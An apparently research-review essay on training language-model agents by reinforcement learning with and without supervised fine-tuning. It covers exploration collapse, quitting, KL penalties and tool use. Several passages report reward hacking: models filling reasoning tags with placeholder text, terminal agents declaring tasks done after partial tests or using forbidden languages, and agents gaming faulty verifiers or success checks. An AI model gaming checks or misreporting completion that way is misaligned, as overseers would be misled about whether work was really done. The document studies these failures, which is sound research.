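*RAGEN*'s main remedy is to train only on starting positions where the outcome is uncertain. The program samples 16 attempts from each position, ranks the positions by how much their rewards vary, and discards those below a cut-off. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. The benefit for GRPO was smaller. The filter can help a model that sometimes succeeds, but not one whose attempts all fail in the same way, because the rewards then don't vary.

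The experiments also give reason to doubt that the models' written reasoning contributed much to their choice of moves. When reasoning brought no extra reward, the models often went back to choosing moves directly, even though the prompt asked them to think first. When the reward depended only on success, some of the reasoning described positions that did not match the board.

### Learning to read the board

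A low success rate can mean that a model solves a few puzzles reliably or many puzzles occasionally. The second case gives reinforcement learning more to learn from. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by measuring how often a model succeeded in one attempt and in at least one of eight. They trained several small models with PPO on Sokoban, Frozen Lake and Sudoku. The table gives the one-attempt success rate first and the eight-attempt rate second.

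| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.3% / 47.3% | 17.2% / 49.2% | 1.6% / 11.3% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 25.6% / 34.0% | 22.1% / 30.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with clearer states | 52.7% / 53.9% | 27.6% / 34.8% | 39.1% / 72.3% |
| SFT on states, then reinforcement learning with clearer states | 59.8% / 69.5% | 70.9% / 75.0% | 59.6% / 94.9% |

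With reinforcement learning alone, the model got slightly better at solving Sokoban in one attempt but much worse at solving it within eight. It became more consistent on some boards and stopped finding solutions to others. On Sudoku, it stopped solving even the few puzzles it could solve before training. Chen and colleagues call this exploration collapse.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to how the puzzles look to a language model. A Sokoban board arrives as rows of symbols such as # and _, which are rare in ordinary text. Perplexity measures roughly how many options a model is choosing between at each token. Each Sokoban cell has only seven possible symbols, so random guessing among them would give a perplexity of 7, but the model averaged 163.9 on the boards. When they added the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals in words, perplexity fell to 19.6.

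Those coordinates are the "clearer states" in the table. On Sokoban, adding them without any SFT accounts for 27 of the 34 points gained over reinforcement learning alone. On Frozen Lake, they account for only about 5 of the 49 points, and SFT accounts for the rest. The split also varies between models. For Qwen2.5-3B, the coordinates lowered single-attempt success on Sokoban from 31.4% to 26.2%, and adding SFT raised it to 49.7%.

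Chen and colleagues built their SFT data from the model's own play, without expert solutions. They asked the model to describe the current position and predict the next one before each move. They then replaced its descriptions and predictions with the true positions, but kept its moves, good or bad. Fine-tuning on the corrected episodes taught the model what its moves do. A similar step might have helped the models that mistook the island's water for the goal, although nobody has tested this.

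Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding correct descriptions and predictions during reinforcement learning instead of teaching them beforehand. This gave 44.5% on Sokoban in one attempt, 37.7% on Frozen Lake and 0.0% on Sudoku, all below the results with SFT. On Sudoku, training with the coordinates but without the extra reward had reached 39.1%. They suggest, tentatively, that the extra reward interfered with the goal of solving the puzzle.

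This Sudoku result probably differs from that of Cai and colleagues, whose model solved nothing without SFT, because the puzzles were different sizes. Cai and colleagues used the standard nine-by-nine grid. Chen and colleagues list only five possible values for each cell, which suggests a small grid with four digits and a blank, and their untrained model could occasionally solve it.

### Runs that worked without demonstrations

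DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned competition mathematics, is the best-known success of reinforcement learning without SFT. Jin and colleagues describe the reward hacking they observed as inconsistent with that result. Chu and colleagues, whose own runs failed, see no conflict because the starting models were different. Their reading is more convincing, because DeepSeek-AI's base model was far larger and already solved about one competition problem in six. The company had earlier tried the same approach on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the competition.

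The reward was also hard to exploit. DeepSeek-AI checked the answers with fixed rules and did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model can learn to fool such a judge during long training. A model can still guess a number, but most competition problems have too many possible answers for guessing to work often.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, had similar success with a seven-billion-parameter model. They trained it on about 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out from people's statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. The training puzzles had three to seven people. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M solved 49% of the puzzles with two people and 1% of those with eight. Afterwards it solved 99% and 67%, although neither size was in the training set. It also did better on competition mathematics.

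The reward had two parts, one for formatting and one for the answer. Correct formatting earned 1 point and bad formatting lost 1. A correct answer earned 2, a wrong one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2. A correct reply therefore scored 3, a well-formatted wrong one −0.5, and a malformed one −3. Refusing to answer scored worse than guessing.

The model found several ways round the early versions of the format rules. It skipped the reasoning section, or put its reasoning in the answer section. It guessed repeatedly, returned to reasoning after it had answered, and filled the reasoning section with a copy of the question or a phrase such as "thinking process here". Xie and colleagues blocked these exploits one by one without using demonstrations. They made the rules stricter, for instance by requiring each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. They also found that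 training progressed similarly when they started from a base model, and concluded that a cold start was helpful but not necessary.

In a third case, SFT could hinder the reinforcement learning that followed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Jigsaw-R1*, trained models that take images as input to reassemble shuffled pictures. The models began close to random guessing on the simplest jigsaws. After reinforcement learning, they solved these almost perfectly and could also handle larger arrangements they had not trained on. Reinforcement learning also generalised better than SFT. Much as in *RAGEN*, the models often chose an answer without using their written reasoning, so a correct solution was not evidence that they had reasoned in the way the format required.

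### Why the results differ

A starting model has to produce answers that the program can score. The Llama model in Chu and colleagues' runs often failed to do this, while the Qwen instruct models in Cai and colleagues' study could learn most of the puzzles without SFT. The Llama family itself is probably not the reason, since reinforcement learning alone raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 8.3% to 21.2% on Sokoban in Chen and colleagues' experiments. That model was much smaller than Chu and colleagues', but it had been trained to follow instructions.

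The starting success rate also matters, but mainly in whether it is above zero. Among tasks that started above zero, the rate was a poor predictor of improvement. Countdown rose from 0.4% to 47.9%, while Sokoban rose only from 16.3% to 25.6% and zebra puzzles stayed near 25%. A few solutions found by a method that works on other puzzles are probably more useful than many lucky guesses. A mixture of difficulties may also help. Three-person knights-and-knaves puzzles could provide early successes for a model that almost never solved seven-person ones, whereas all of Cai and colleagues' Sudoku boards were too hard.

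Rewards for formatting make progress difficult to judge, but they don't by themselves prevent a model from learning. In GeneralPoints, moving from five illegal equations to five legal but wrong ones raises the return halfway from its minimum to the return for a solution on the first attempt. In *Logic-RL*, moving from a malformed reply to a well-formatted wrong answer raises the reward by about 40% of its range, and the model still learned to solve the puzzles. In Cai and colleagues' Sudoku runs, the model learned only the formatting, even though it was worth just a tenth of the maximum reward.

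Demonstrations might not have prevented the exploits in *Logic-RL*. They could have shown the model the intended format, but a loose check would still have given full marks to a reply that skipped the reasoning and gave the right answer. If the model had produced such replies during reinforcement learning, the reward would not have discouraged them until Xie and colleagues changed the rule.

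## What supervised fine-tuning changes before reinforcement learning begins

The agent in the imaginary puzzle solved only 2% of the puzzles it tried, so it scored better by quitting at once. Suppose a developer fine-tunes it on recorded solutions and its success rate rises to 70%. Trying then returns 90 × 0.7 − 50 = 13 points on average, while quitting still returns −1. The table compares the two agents when reinforcement learning begins. Both quit 5% of their episodes, so all differences between them come from skill.

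| | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate when trying | 2% | 70% |
| Average return from trying | −48.2 | 13 |
| Gradient on quitting | 2.24 | −0.67 |
| Gradient on skill | 1.68 | 18.0 |
| Average GRPO advantage of one quit among three tries | +1.65 | −0.57 |
| Standard deviation of returns | 16 | 40 |
| Groups of four in which all returns are equal | 75% | 20% |

With the same rewards as before, the gradient on quitting is now negative, so training discourages quitting from the first update, and the gradient on skill is more than ten times larger. The 70% success rate is an assumption, but any rate above 54% would make the gradient on quitting negative. If an agent started slightly below 54%, training would probably soon discourage quitting too, because the agent's success rate would rise past that threshold.

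### Actions that the program can read

A good move gets no reward if the program can't extract it from the model's reply. *Cell-o1* (2025), which trained a model on puzzles about labelling batches of biological cells, reports that a model that had only been pretrained made no meaningful progress under reinforcement learning. It kept making formatting errors and assigning the wrong labels, its rewards were zero or negative, and its policy stagnated. SFT on worked examples taught the model the format and some of the reasoning.

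Readable output also lets the reward separate bad attempts from slightly better ones. In *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), which covers code generation in less common programming languages, most programs from the base model contained syntax errors and scored close to zero. After SFT the programs compiled, and although many were still wrong, some passed more tests than others, so GRPO had better attempts to reinforce.

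The standard SFT loss counts every token equally, so when an agent's reply contains a long stretch of reasoning and a short action, the action gets little of the total weight even though it is the part that matters. *Agentic-TTT* (2026) gave action tokens four times the weight of other tokens during SFT. Invalid actions fell from 4.08% to 1.72%, and the agent's score after the same reinforcement learning rose from 0.464 to 0.510.

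An agent that has learned to make valid moves through SFT may still not choose good ones. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a board puzzle in which the agent moves objects into buckets and must infer a hidden rule. After SFT, the agent picked a valid object 99.97% of the time but matched the demonstrated move much less often. Some of those mismatches were harmless, because several moves can be legal on the same board. SFT was meant to teach the interface and leave the rule for reinforcement learning to find. It may do little more than this in some tool-using agents. For the search agents in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), SFT left final accuracy about the same but prevented occasional collapses into unreadable commands.

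Demonstrations also rarely show what to do after a mistake. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Agents trained by SFT gave an invalid command in 50.9% of episodes, about the same as the 50.0% for agents that had learned from a teacher's corrections to their own attempts. But repeated invalid commands made up 10.10% of all actions after SFT and only 3.19% after the corrections. The SFT agents had evidently not learned to try something else when a command failed.

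### A higher success rate and more useful comparisons

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a solution after the agent has produced one, whereas supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the demonstrated tokens however unlikely they were beforehand.

Improvements in each move also compound. If the puzzle needs ten correct moves in a row and each is right with the same probability, an agent that gets 68% of its moves right solves the puzzle about 2% of the time, and one that gets 96.5% right solves it 70% of the time. SFT trains each of the ten moves separately, whereas the agent receives an end-of-episode reward only when all ten are right.

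A higher success rate also leaves fewer groups in which every episode scores the same. Before SFT, about a quarter of the groups in the puzzle have mixed returns, but 70% of those contain only quits and failures, and training on those groups teaches the agent to quit. After SFT, about 80% of the groups have mixed returns, and fewer than 1% of these lack a solution.

Razin and colleagues' theorem does not identify which behaviour the variation in returns favours. So it cannot fully explain the weak agent's problem, which is partly that its returns do vary, in a way that rewards quitting.

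### How much SFT was enough

If SFT helps mainly by making rewards vary, a little of it should be enough. Razin and colleagues tested this prediction on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories on which reinforcement learning alone had done badly. The reward on test questions was 0.116 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.544 with a full round of SFT first. When they cut SFT to 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the training steps, the model still reached 96% of the training reward it reached with full SFT.

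Reinforcement learning also became more effective after SFT. It added roughly 5 to 18 times as much reward as it had to the original model, depending on the amount of SFT, and far fewer prompts had rewards that barely varied.

A simpler explanation is that a few examples taught the model to answer the question instead of continuing the story. Both explanations could be true, because the rewards could hardly vary until the model began to answer. Still, the result suggests that the necessary lesson was easy to teach. But a puzzle that needs ten correct moves may require more than a change of format, and these were small models from before 2023 that wrote a single reply per episode.

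Later work gives some support for small warm-ups. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained models on health records, found that relatively few examples were enough, including examples written by another language model. Here SFT both fixed the format and supplied medical knowledge that the model lacked.

The content of the demonstrations can matter as much as their number. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations should cover many ways of reasoning. In their method, a teacher model uses the student's failed attempts to write corrective instructions, such as working backwards from the goal or checking a step before moving on, and then generates demonstrations that follow them. Models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters did better on grade-school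 maths and knights-and-knaves puzzles after reinforcement learning when they were first fine-tuned on this more varied data.

Yao and colleagues think small models need demonstrations before reinforcement learning because it rarely leads them to new ways of reasoning. The KL penalty keeps them close to the reference model, and the training algorithm limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The seven-billion-parameter model in *Logic-RL* learned the same type of puzzle without demonstrations, so the argument probably applies less to larger models.

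### The starting rate of giving up

Because the probabilities of the agent's possible first moves add up to 1, SFT that makes a useful first move more likely must make at least one other move less likely, and that move may be quitting. In the two-parameter model, lowering the starting quitting rate from 5% to 1% was enough to keep the weak agent trying, even with the same starting skill.

Developers can remove demonstrations of giving up so that the agent has none to imitate. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, had a stronger model attempt each task four times and kept only the 3,578 successful attempts, about half of the total.

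If the demonstrations contain idling, the agent can learn to idle even more than the demonstrators did. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained a network to play Minecraft by imitating players in online videos. The human players pressed nothing in about 35% of frames, for example while waiting for something to finish. Early versions of the network often did nothing in more than 95% of frames. After the researchers removed idle frames from the data, the network crafted more items.

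Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, deliberately used SFT to make models give up more often, so that they would say "I don't know" instead of giving wrong answers. In one experiment, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" on every training question that Granite-3.3-2B, an instruct model with two billion parameters, had got wrong. They fine-tuned the model on this data and then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.25 for "I don't know". The table gives the results on MATH, a set of competition problems. The average reward is calculated from the other columns.

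| Granite-3.3-2B on MATH | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% | −0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% | 0.32 |
| SFT with "I don't know", then reinforcement learning | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% | −0.22 |

Under this reward, answering is better than abstaining whenever the model has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. The model that had learned to abstain therefore abstained far too often and scored worse than the untrained model under the reward used to train it.

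Reinforcement learning alone had the opposite problem, because the model initially abstained only 0.03% of the time. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an "I don't know" for GRPO to reinforce. On medical multiple-choice questions, the same model started at 6.6%, so about 42% of groups would contain one. When Jha and colleagues set the reward for abstaining on these questions to 0, reinforcement learning alone raised abstention to 78%.

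They attribute the poor results after SFT to the model already answering "I don't know" about 60% of the time, a level from which reinforcement learning could not recover. This explanation fits the maths results but not the medical ones, where the model abstained only 8% of the time after the same training, with the same −0.25 reward for abstaining. The test sets had only about 100 questions each, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0% and 81% is too large to be due to chance.

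Besides making the model less willing to answer, supervised fine-tuning seems to have damaged its ability to solve the maths problems. When "I don't know" was penalised by 0.95, almost as much as a wrong answer, the fine-tuned model abstained on just 5.4% of the problems, so reinforcement learning could undo the abstaining if the penalty was large enough. But the model solved only 25.2% of the problems, compared with 46.0% before training.

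### What the KL penalty pulls towards

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) follows the usual practice of using the model after SFT as both the starting policy and the reference for the KL penalty. The penalty therefore pulls the agent towards the demonstrated behaviour, but with a weak reference model it would pull the agent back towards failure.

A short derivation gives the best policy under the penalty. Let $R(y)$ be the return of an episode $y$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be its probability under the reference model. The agent's probabilities $\pi(y)$ should maximise

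$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

subject to adding up to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026) enforces that condition with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

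where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy starts from the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the return. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution.

With $\beta = 20$, the factor in the imaginary puzzle is $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ for a solution, $e^{-0.05} \approx 0.95$ for quitting and $e^{-2.5} \approx 0.08$ for a failure.

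| | Solves | Fails | Quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reference model (skill 2%) | 1.9% | 93.1% | 5.0% |
| Best policy with that reference | 53.1% | 28.9% | 18.0% |
| Reference model after SFT (skill 70%) | 66.5% | 28.5% | 5.0% |
| Best policy with that reference | 98.6% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Solving is the most likely outcome under the best policy in both cases. *EXACT* (2026) also proves that the objective has only one maximum over the possible sets of probabilities, so there is no second maximum at quitting. The weak agent's trouble must therefore come from the path it takes towards the maximum during training.

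During training, the model samples some replies, receives rewards and adjusts. It doesn't work out the best policy by listing every possible reply, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The weak agent samples 2.6 quits for every solution, so it learns to quit before it has seen enough solutions to learn from them.

A smaller $\beta$ allows a better final policy, but it also lets the weak agent quit more often during training. Always quitting would have a KL divergence of 3.0 from the starting policy, which gives a penalty of 60 points at $\beta = 20$. In the two-parameter model with exact gradients, this penalty keeps the quitting rate below 36%. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy solves nearly every puzzle, but the weak agent's quitting rate rises above 90% before the agent recovers.

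Real training runs use even weaker penalties. *GRADUS* (2026), which trains agents with GRPO after SFT, sets the coefficient to 0.01. GRPO divides returns by their standard deviation, which is about 16 for the weak agent, so a coefficient of 0.01 corresponds to a $\beta$ of very roughly 0.16 in the puzzle. The penalty for always quitting would then be half a point. At that setting, SFT protects the agent mainly because trying now has a higher expected return than quitting, and the KL penalty adds little.

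The KL penalty can matter more when a task has many stages and the agent needs skills that don't earn any reward yet. Two game-playing systems that predate the current language-model agents show this. The first is AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program described by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. In a simplified test, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of only 149. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning starting from the imitating agent reached 1,020. Adding a KL penalty towards that agent raised the rating to 1,400, and rewards for following human strategies raised it to 1,540, so a good start helped much more when training also kept the agent close to it. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports a similar result in Minecraft, where the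 goal was to make a diamond pickaxe. An agent starting from random weights earned almost no reward. Starting from a network trained on general videos, it earned about 13, and starting from that network after further imitation of the first few minutes of play, it earned 25. Without the KL penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent never got beyond the four items it could already make. The researchers concluded that it had probably forgotten the later skills before it had a chance to use them. They used the less common form of the KL penalty, with the two models swapped.

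A strong pull towards demonstrations is harmful if the reference model gives too little probability to other behaviour. In the formula, an episode that the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero, however high its return. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested the effect with a reference policy whose average behaviour reached 60% of the best possible performance. As the researchers made that policy less varied, the KL term and the gradients became very large, and learning slowed or failed. OpenAI avoided part of this problem by steadily reducing the penalty during training.

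### Loopholes that pay more than solving

Suppose the puzzle's checking program has a bug that gives 60 points to an agent that triggers it, while a solution earns 40. The fine-tuned model triggers the bug by accident in one episode in 1,000. At $\beta = 20$, the best policy solves 98% of the puzzles and uses the bug in 0.4% of episodes. At $\beta = 2$, the best policy uses the bug in 97% of episodes.

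SFT makes the bug less attractive because it makes solutions more common in the reference model. The objective favours the bug over solving once $\beta$ falls below 6.8 with the weak model as the reference, and below 3.1 with the fine-tuned model. Normal practice corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.16, far below both thresholds, so there the objective favours the bug with or without SFT. Whether the agent learns to use the bug depends on how soon it finds it.

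A good initialisation is more useful against a trick that earns less reward than the real task. VPT's Minecraft agents could make an item, such as a crafting table, appear without crafting it by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The agent was rewarded for the item but couldn't use it. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the agent that started from general videos learned the trick and never made a pickaxe. The agent with extra training on the first minutes of play did not adopt it. It had repeatedly seen players craft real tables, which led to tools and further rewards that the fake ones could not provide.

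That protection disappears when the shortcut earns at least as much reward as the real task (in Boat Race, the two earn the same). *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied reasoning models that were asked to infer a general rule from examples. Some models found answers that satisfied the checking program without inferring any rule, and they did so more often on complex tasks and when they had more computing time to answer. The experiments also showed that the training reward could produce this behaviour.

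More capable agents may find shortcuts that weaker ones miss. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent for the dungeon game NetHack that was trained with extra rewards based on a language model's judgement of what counts as progress. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and it appeared to succeed in an unprecedented 40% of games. It had actually stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. Monsters then changed their appearance at random, and the program recorded a success when one beside the agent happened to look like the Oracle. Earlier agents had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had made the new one better at exploring.

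## Tool-using agents trained with and without demonstrations

An agent that uses websites, search engines or a command line has to write commands with the right names and arguments, sometimes dozens of them for one task. Several teams have trained such agents by reinforcement learning both with and without SFT on demonstrations. The runs without SFT often went badly, and researchers tend to cite them as evidence that SFT is necessary, whether the agent exploited the reward, learned nothing, or learned something and then collapsed.

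### A web agent that did not improve

*WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B to carry out tasks on five kinds of website, including a forum, an online shop and a map service. The agent reads the page's HTML and replies with an action. An episode ends when the agent writes an exit command or reaches the step limit. Fixed rules then give a reward of 1 if the task was completed and 0 otherwise.

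The untrained model completed 6.1% of the 165 test tasks. After reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO adapted to multi-step tasks, it did slightly worse. In another copy of the model, SFT on 9,460 demonstrations raised the success rate to 20.0%, and the same reinforcement learning then raised it to 33.9%.

The run without SFT failed to learn. Exiting early earned a reward of 0, the same as any other failure, so there was no incentive to give up. Wei and colleagues report no exploit. They suggest the model rarely earned a reward because many of its actions were incomplete, for example missing a required argument.

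That is plausible, but a success rate of 6.1% might have been enough to start from. If every task had a 6.1% chance of success, about 40% of groups of eight episodes would contain at least one success. A model of the same size and family learned Countdown from a success rate of 0.4%. However, the web agent's successes were probably concentrated on a few easy tasks, so on most tasks a group would contain only failures and provide no signal. Before training, the agent completed 13.3% of the tasks on GitLab, a site for managing code, and none on the map.

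SFT also did more than correct the format, since it more than tripled the success rate before reinforcement learning began.

### Choosing between tools

Agents often pick a tool with more authority than a task requires, such as an administrator's override to change one setting. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tried to train agents out of this habit. Each of their scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which can do the job. During training, a high-privilege tool works at once, but an ordinary tool returns an error on the first call and works on the second, so the agent has to learn to retry it.

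| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completes the task with ordinary tools only | 1 |
| Tries all three ordinary tools before any high-privilege one, but doesn't complete the task with ordinary tools only | 0.3 |
| Uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones | −1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 |

A further adjustment for length and efficiency can add up to 0.1 or take away up to 0.6.

When Yang and colleagues applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the reward quickly fell to near zero and stayed there. When they first used supervised fine-tuning on 1,994 demonstrations, the reward during GRPO rose steadily and came close to its maximum. They think the original model lacked practice with tool calls over several turns, so it struggled to write valid ones and rarely earned a reward.

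The reward table allows another explanation. An agent that calls no tools gets 0.1 before the adjustment. If every other attempt ends either in a proper solution or in the −1 penalty, the break-even formula gives

$$p^* = \frac{0.1 - (-1)}{1 - (-1)} = 0.55,$$

so using tools is worthwhile only for an agent that solves more than 55% of its tasks properly. In a separate test, the untrained Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool too early in 64.9% of scenarios. Even if it had handled all the others perfectly, it would have averaged about −0.30 under this reward and done better by leaving the tools alone.

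Such an agent would earn a reward near zero, but so would an agent that wrote only garbled tool calls. Yang and colleagues don't break down the agent's behaviour in this run. They describe the reward as falling, which counts against penalty avoidance, because an agent's reward normally rises as it learns to avoid a penalty. The run is best classed as a collapse with an unknown cause.

### Terminal agents with no SFT, narrow SFT and diverse SFT

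*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether SFT prevents reward hacking. On each turn, its command-line agents write some reasoning and then either enter a shell command or declare the task done. Automatic tests check the result.

The researchers prepared three sets of demonstrations for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The narrow set contained about 13,600 episodes, mainly from two sources. The diverse set contained about 78,000 episodes from a wider range of sources. The third was a random sample of the diverse set, the same size as the narrow set. GPT-5.4 labelled the episodes for 60 skills, such as searching files or installing a package. The narrow set consisted mostly of moving around the file system and writing files, with almost no examples of running Python, running tests or installing software.

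Yao and colleagues then applied the same reinforcement learning to a model from each set and to one without SFT. The reward was 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. The model without SFT had the lowest final average score on four benchmarks. The models trained on the narrow set and the small diverse set scored similarly after SFT, but after reinforcement learning the one trained on diverse demonstrations scored much higher. Those two sets were the same size, so the difference probably came from their content.

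All scores were low. On a scale of 0 to 100, the untrained model averaged 5.7, and the model with SFT on the full diverse set averaged 12.5. Reinforcement learning, helped by a small penalty for repeating commands, raised that to 19.4.

The run without SFT is evidence of weak learning rather than reward hacking, because the binary reward gives an agent that stops early the same score as one that fails in any other way. The model may still have learned something, even though it scored lowest. In the same evaluations, another team's eight-billion-parameter model, trained by reinforcement learning alone, averaged 14.6. Two models from other teams that had both SFT and reinforcement learning averaged 14.7 and 14.8. The eight-billion-parameter model had a different command interface and about four times as many training tasks as Yao and colleagues used, and either difference may have made up for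 the missing demonstrations.

Their explanation is that SFT supplies skills and reinforcement learning mainly changes how an agent combines them. To test it, they compared the fine-tuned model's episodes on 589 tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Rare skills stayed rare, and which skills appeared together barely changed, with a correlation of 0.83. The selection of skills for each task changed much more, with a correlation of only 0.27.

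If this is right, an agent that has never learned to run a test suite is unlikely to learn to do so during reinforcement learning. The evidence is indirect, because the labels record only whether a skill appears in an episode, not whether the agent used it well. But the explanation fits another result, in which training on only two of eight task areas raised the share of held-out tasks solved from 32.3% to 49.2%, compared with 53.9% for training on all eight. The agent could evidently transfer good habits, such as checking its work, to areas where it already had the skills.

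### Partial credit and stopping early

The reward hacking appeared in earlier runs, in which Yao and colleagues used a different collection of tasks called TermiGen. The agent could earn partial credit:

$$r = 0.5 \times (\text{share of tests passed}) + 0.5 \times (\text{1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0}).$$

An agent that passes eight of ten tests gets a reward of 0.4, and one that passes all ten gets 1. A weak agent may still earn more on average by stopping at a partial solution than by attempting the full one.

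Suppose the agent has done enough to pass eight tests, and that running out of turns scores 0, as it did in the benchmark evaluations. Declaring the task done then guarantees a reward of 0.4. Working on the last two tests has a higher expected reward only if the agent finishes more than 40% of the time. With the binary reward, stopping at eight tests scores 0, so the agent loses nothing by carrying on.

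GRPO strengthens the incentive to stop with a partial score. When every other episode in a group scores 0, it reinforces an episode that stops with 0.4 as strongly as it would reinforce a full solution.

When training began from the model with narrow SFT, the reward and the score on an evaluation with the same kind of tasks both rose. But the model did worse on the outside benchmarks than it had before reinforcement learning, and its replies became shorter during training. After examining the episodes, Yao and colleagues concluded that the agent had mainly learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task done.

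They repeated the training from the model with full diverse SFT, with everything else unchanged. This time the benchmark scores improved with both partial-credit and binary rewards.

| Starting model | Binary reward, filtered tasks | Partial credit, TermiGen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | Lowest benchmark score | Not tested |
| Narrow SFT | Well below diverse SFT of the same size | Training reward rose, benchmark scores fell |
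| Diverse SFT | Well above narrow SFT of the same size | Benchmark scores rose |

The evidence for early termination is reasonable but incomplete. The agent did learn something, since its training reward rose. What it learned did not carry over to the benchmarks, where its scores fell, though ordinary overfitting could have the same effect. Its shorter replies suggest early stopping, but an agent that has become more efficient also writes less. The most direct evidence is in the episodes. Yao and colleagues give their conclusion about these but do not report how often the agent declared success while tests were still failing.

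Faulty tests make the result harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 judged only 10.1% of the TermiGen tasks to be sound. In 51.4%, an agent could pass the tests without doing the work. An agent that does very little on such a task and then stops may earn full marks, so its short replies would look like early termination even though partial credit played no part. The evaluation with tasks of the same kind may well have had the same faults. If so, its rising scores are weak evidence that the agent improved at the work.

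With partial credit, Yao and colleagues compared SFT on 13,600 narrow demonstrations with SFT on the full 78,000 diverse ones. They used the smaller diverse set only in the comparison with the binary reward. The protection could therefore have come from the number of demonstrations, their variety, or both.

They suggest that an agent with the skills to finish a task has less reason to take a shortcut. This agrees with the break-even calculation. An agent that has seen few examples of running Python or installing a package may have little chance of passing the remaining tests, so it takes the 0.4 reward. Broader SFT could raise that chance above 40%, at which point finishing would have the higher expected reward.

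SFT may also have made the hack easier. Every converted demonstration ended with the agent declaring the task done, so the model had thousands of examples of the action it later misused. The untrained model could presumably also declare a task done, since the interface allows it. But nobody trained a model on the partial reward without SFT, so the experiment can't show whether starting from scratch would have increased or decreased early termination. It supports only the narrower claim that broader or more numerous demonstrations reduced a hack that had appeared after narrow ones.

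Early termination seems to have mattered little under the binary reward. Yao and colleagues took the model trained with diverse SFT and then reinforcement learning, and measured how well various habits predicted whether it would succeed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Declaring a task done straight after an error, or without checking first, scored 0.507. Repeating similar commands scored 0.631 and was a sign of failure.

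A more skilled agent can still exploit a faulty test. In TMax, the larger collection from which Yao and colleagues took their filtered tasks, one task asked the agent to imitate a program that compares version numbers. The agent noticed that the program reported success for every input, wrote a replacement that did the same, and received full reward. Another task required it to produce an answer with a C++ program. Its program kept timing out, so it computed the answer in Python, which the instructions forbade, and again received full reward.

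GPT-5.4 found a fault in more than 60% of the TMax tasks. The true share may be higher, because when Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 15 tasks that GPT-5.4 had passed, it judged only six of them sound. Still, a model trained on 3,500 random TMax tasks averaged 17.7 on the benchmarks, compared with 12.5 after SFT alone, so the faulty tasks did not prevent useful learning.

### Agents that learned without SFT

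The search agent in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation*, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned well without demonstrations. On each turn it searches, records facts from the results, or answers. The paper measures performance as the share of exactly correct answers across seven sets of questions.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
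|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 34.9% | 51.2% |
| SFT on 600 demonstrations | 32.3% | 49.5% |

The demonstrations were the model's own successful attempts, so they could teach it a consistent format but little that was new. They lowered accuracy slightly at both stages. The final gap of 1.7 points is small enough to be variation between runs.

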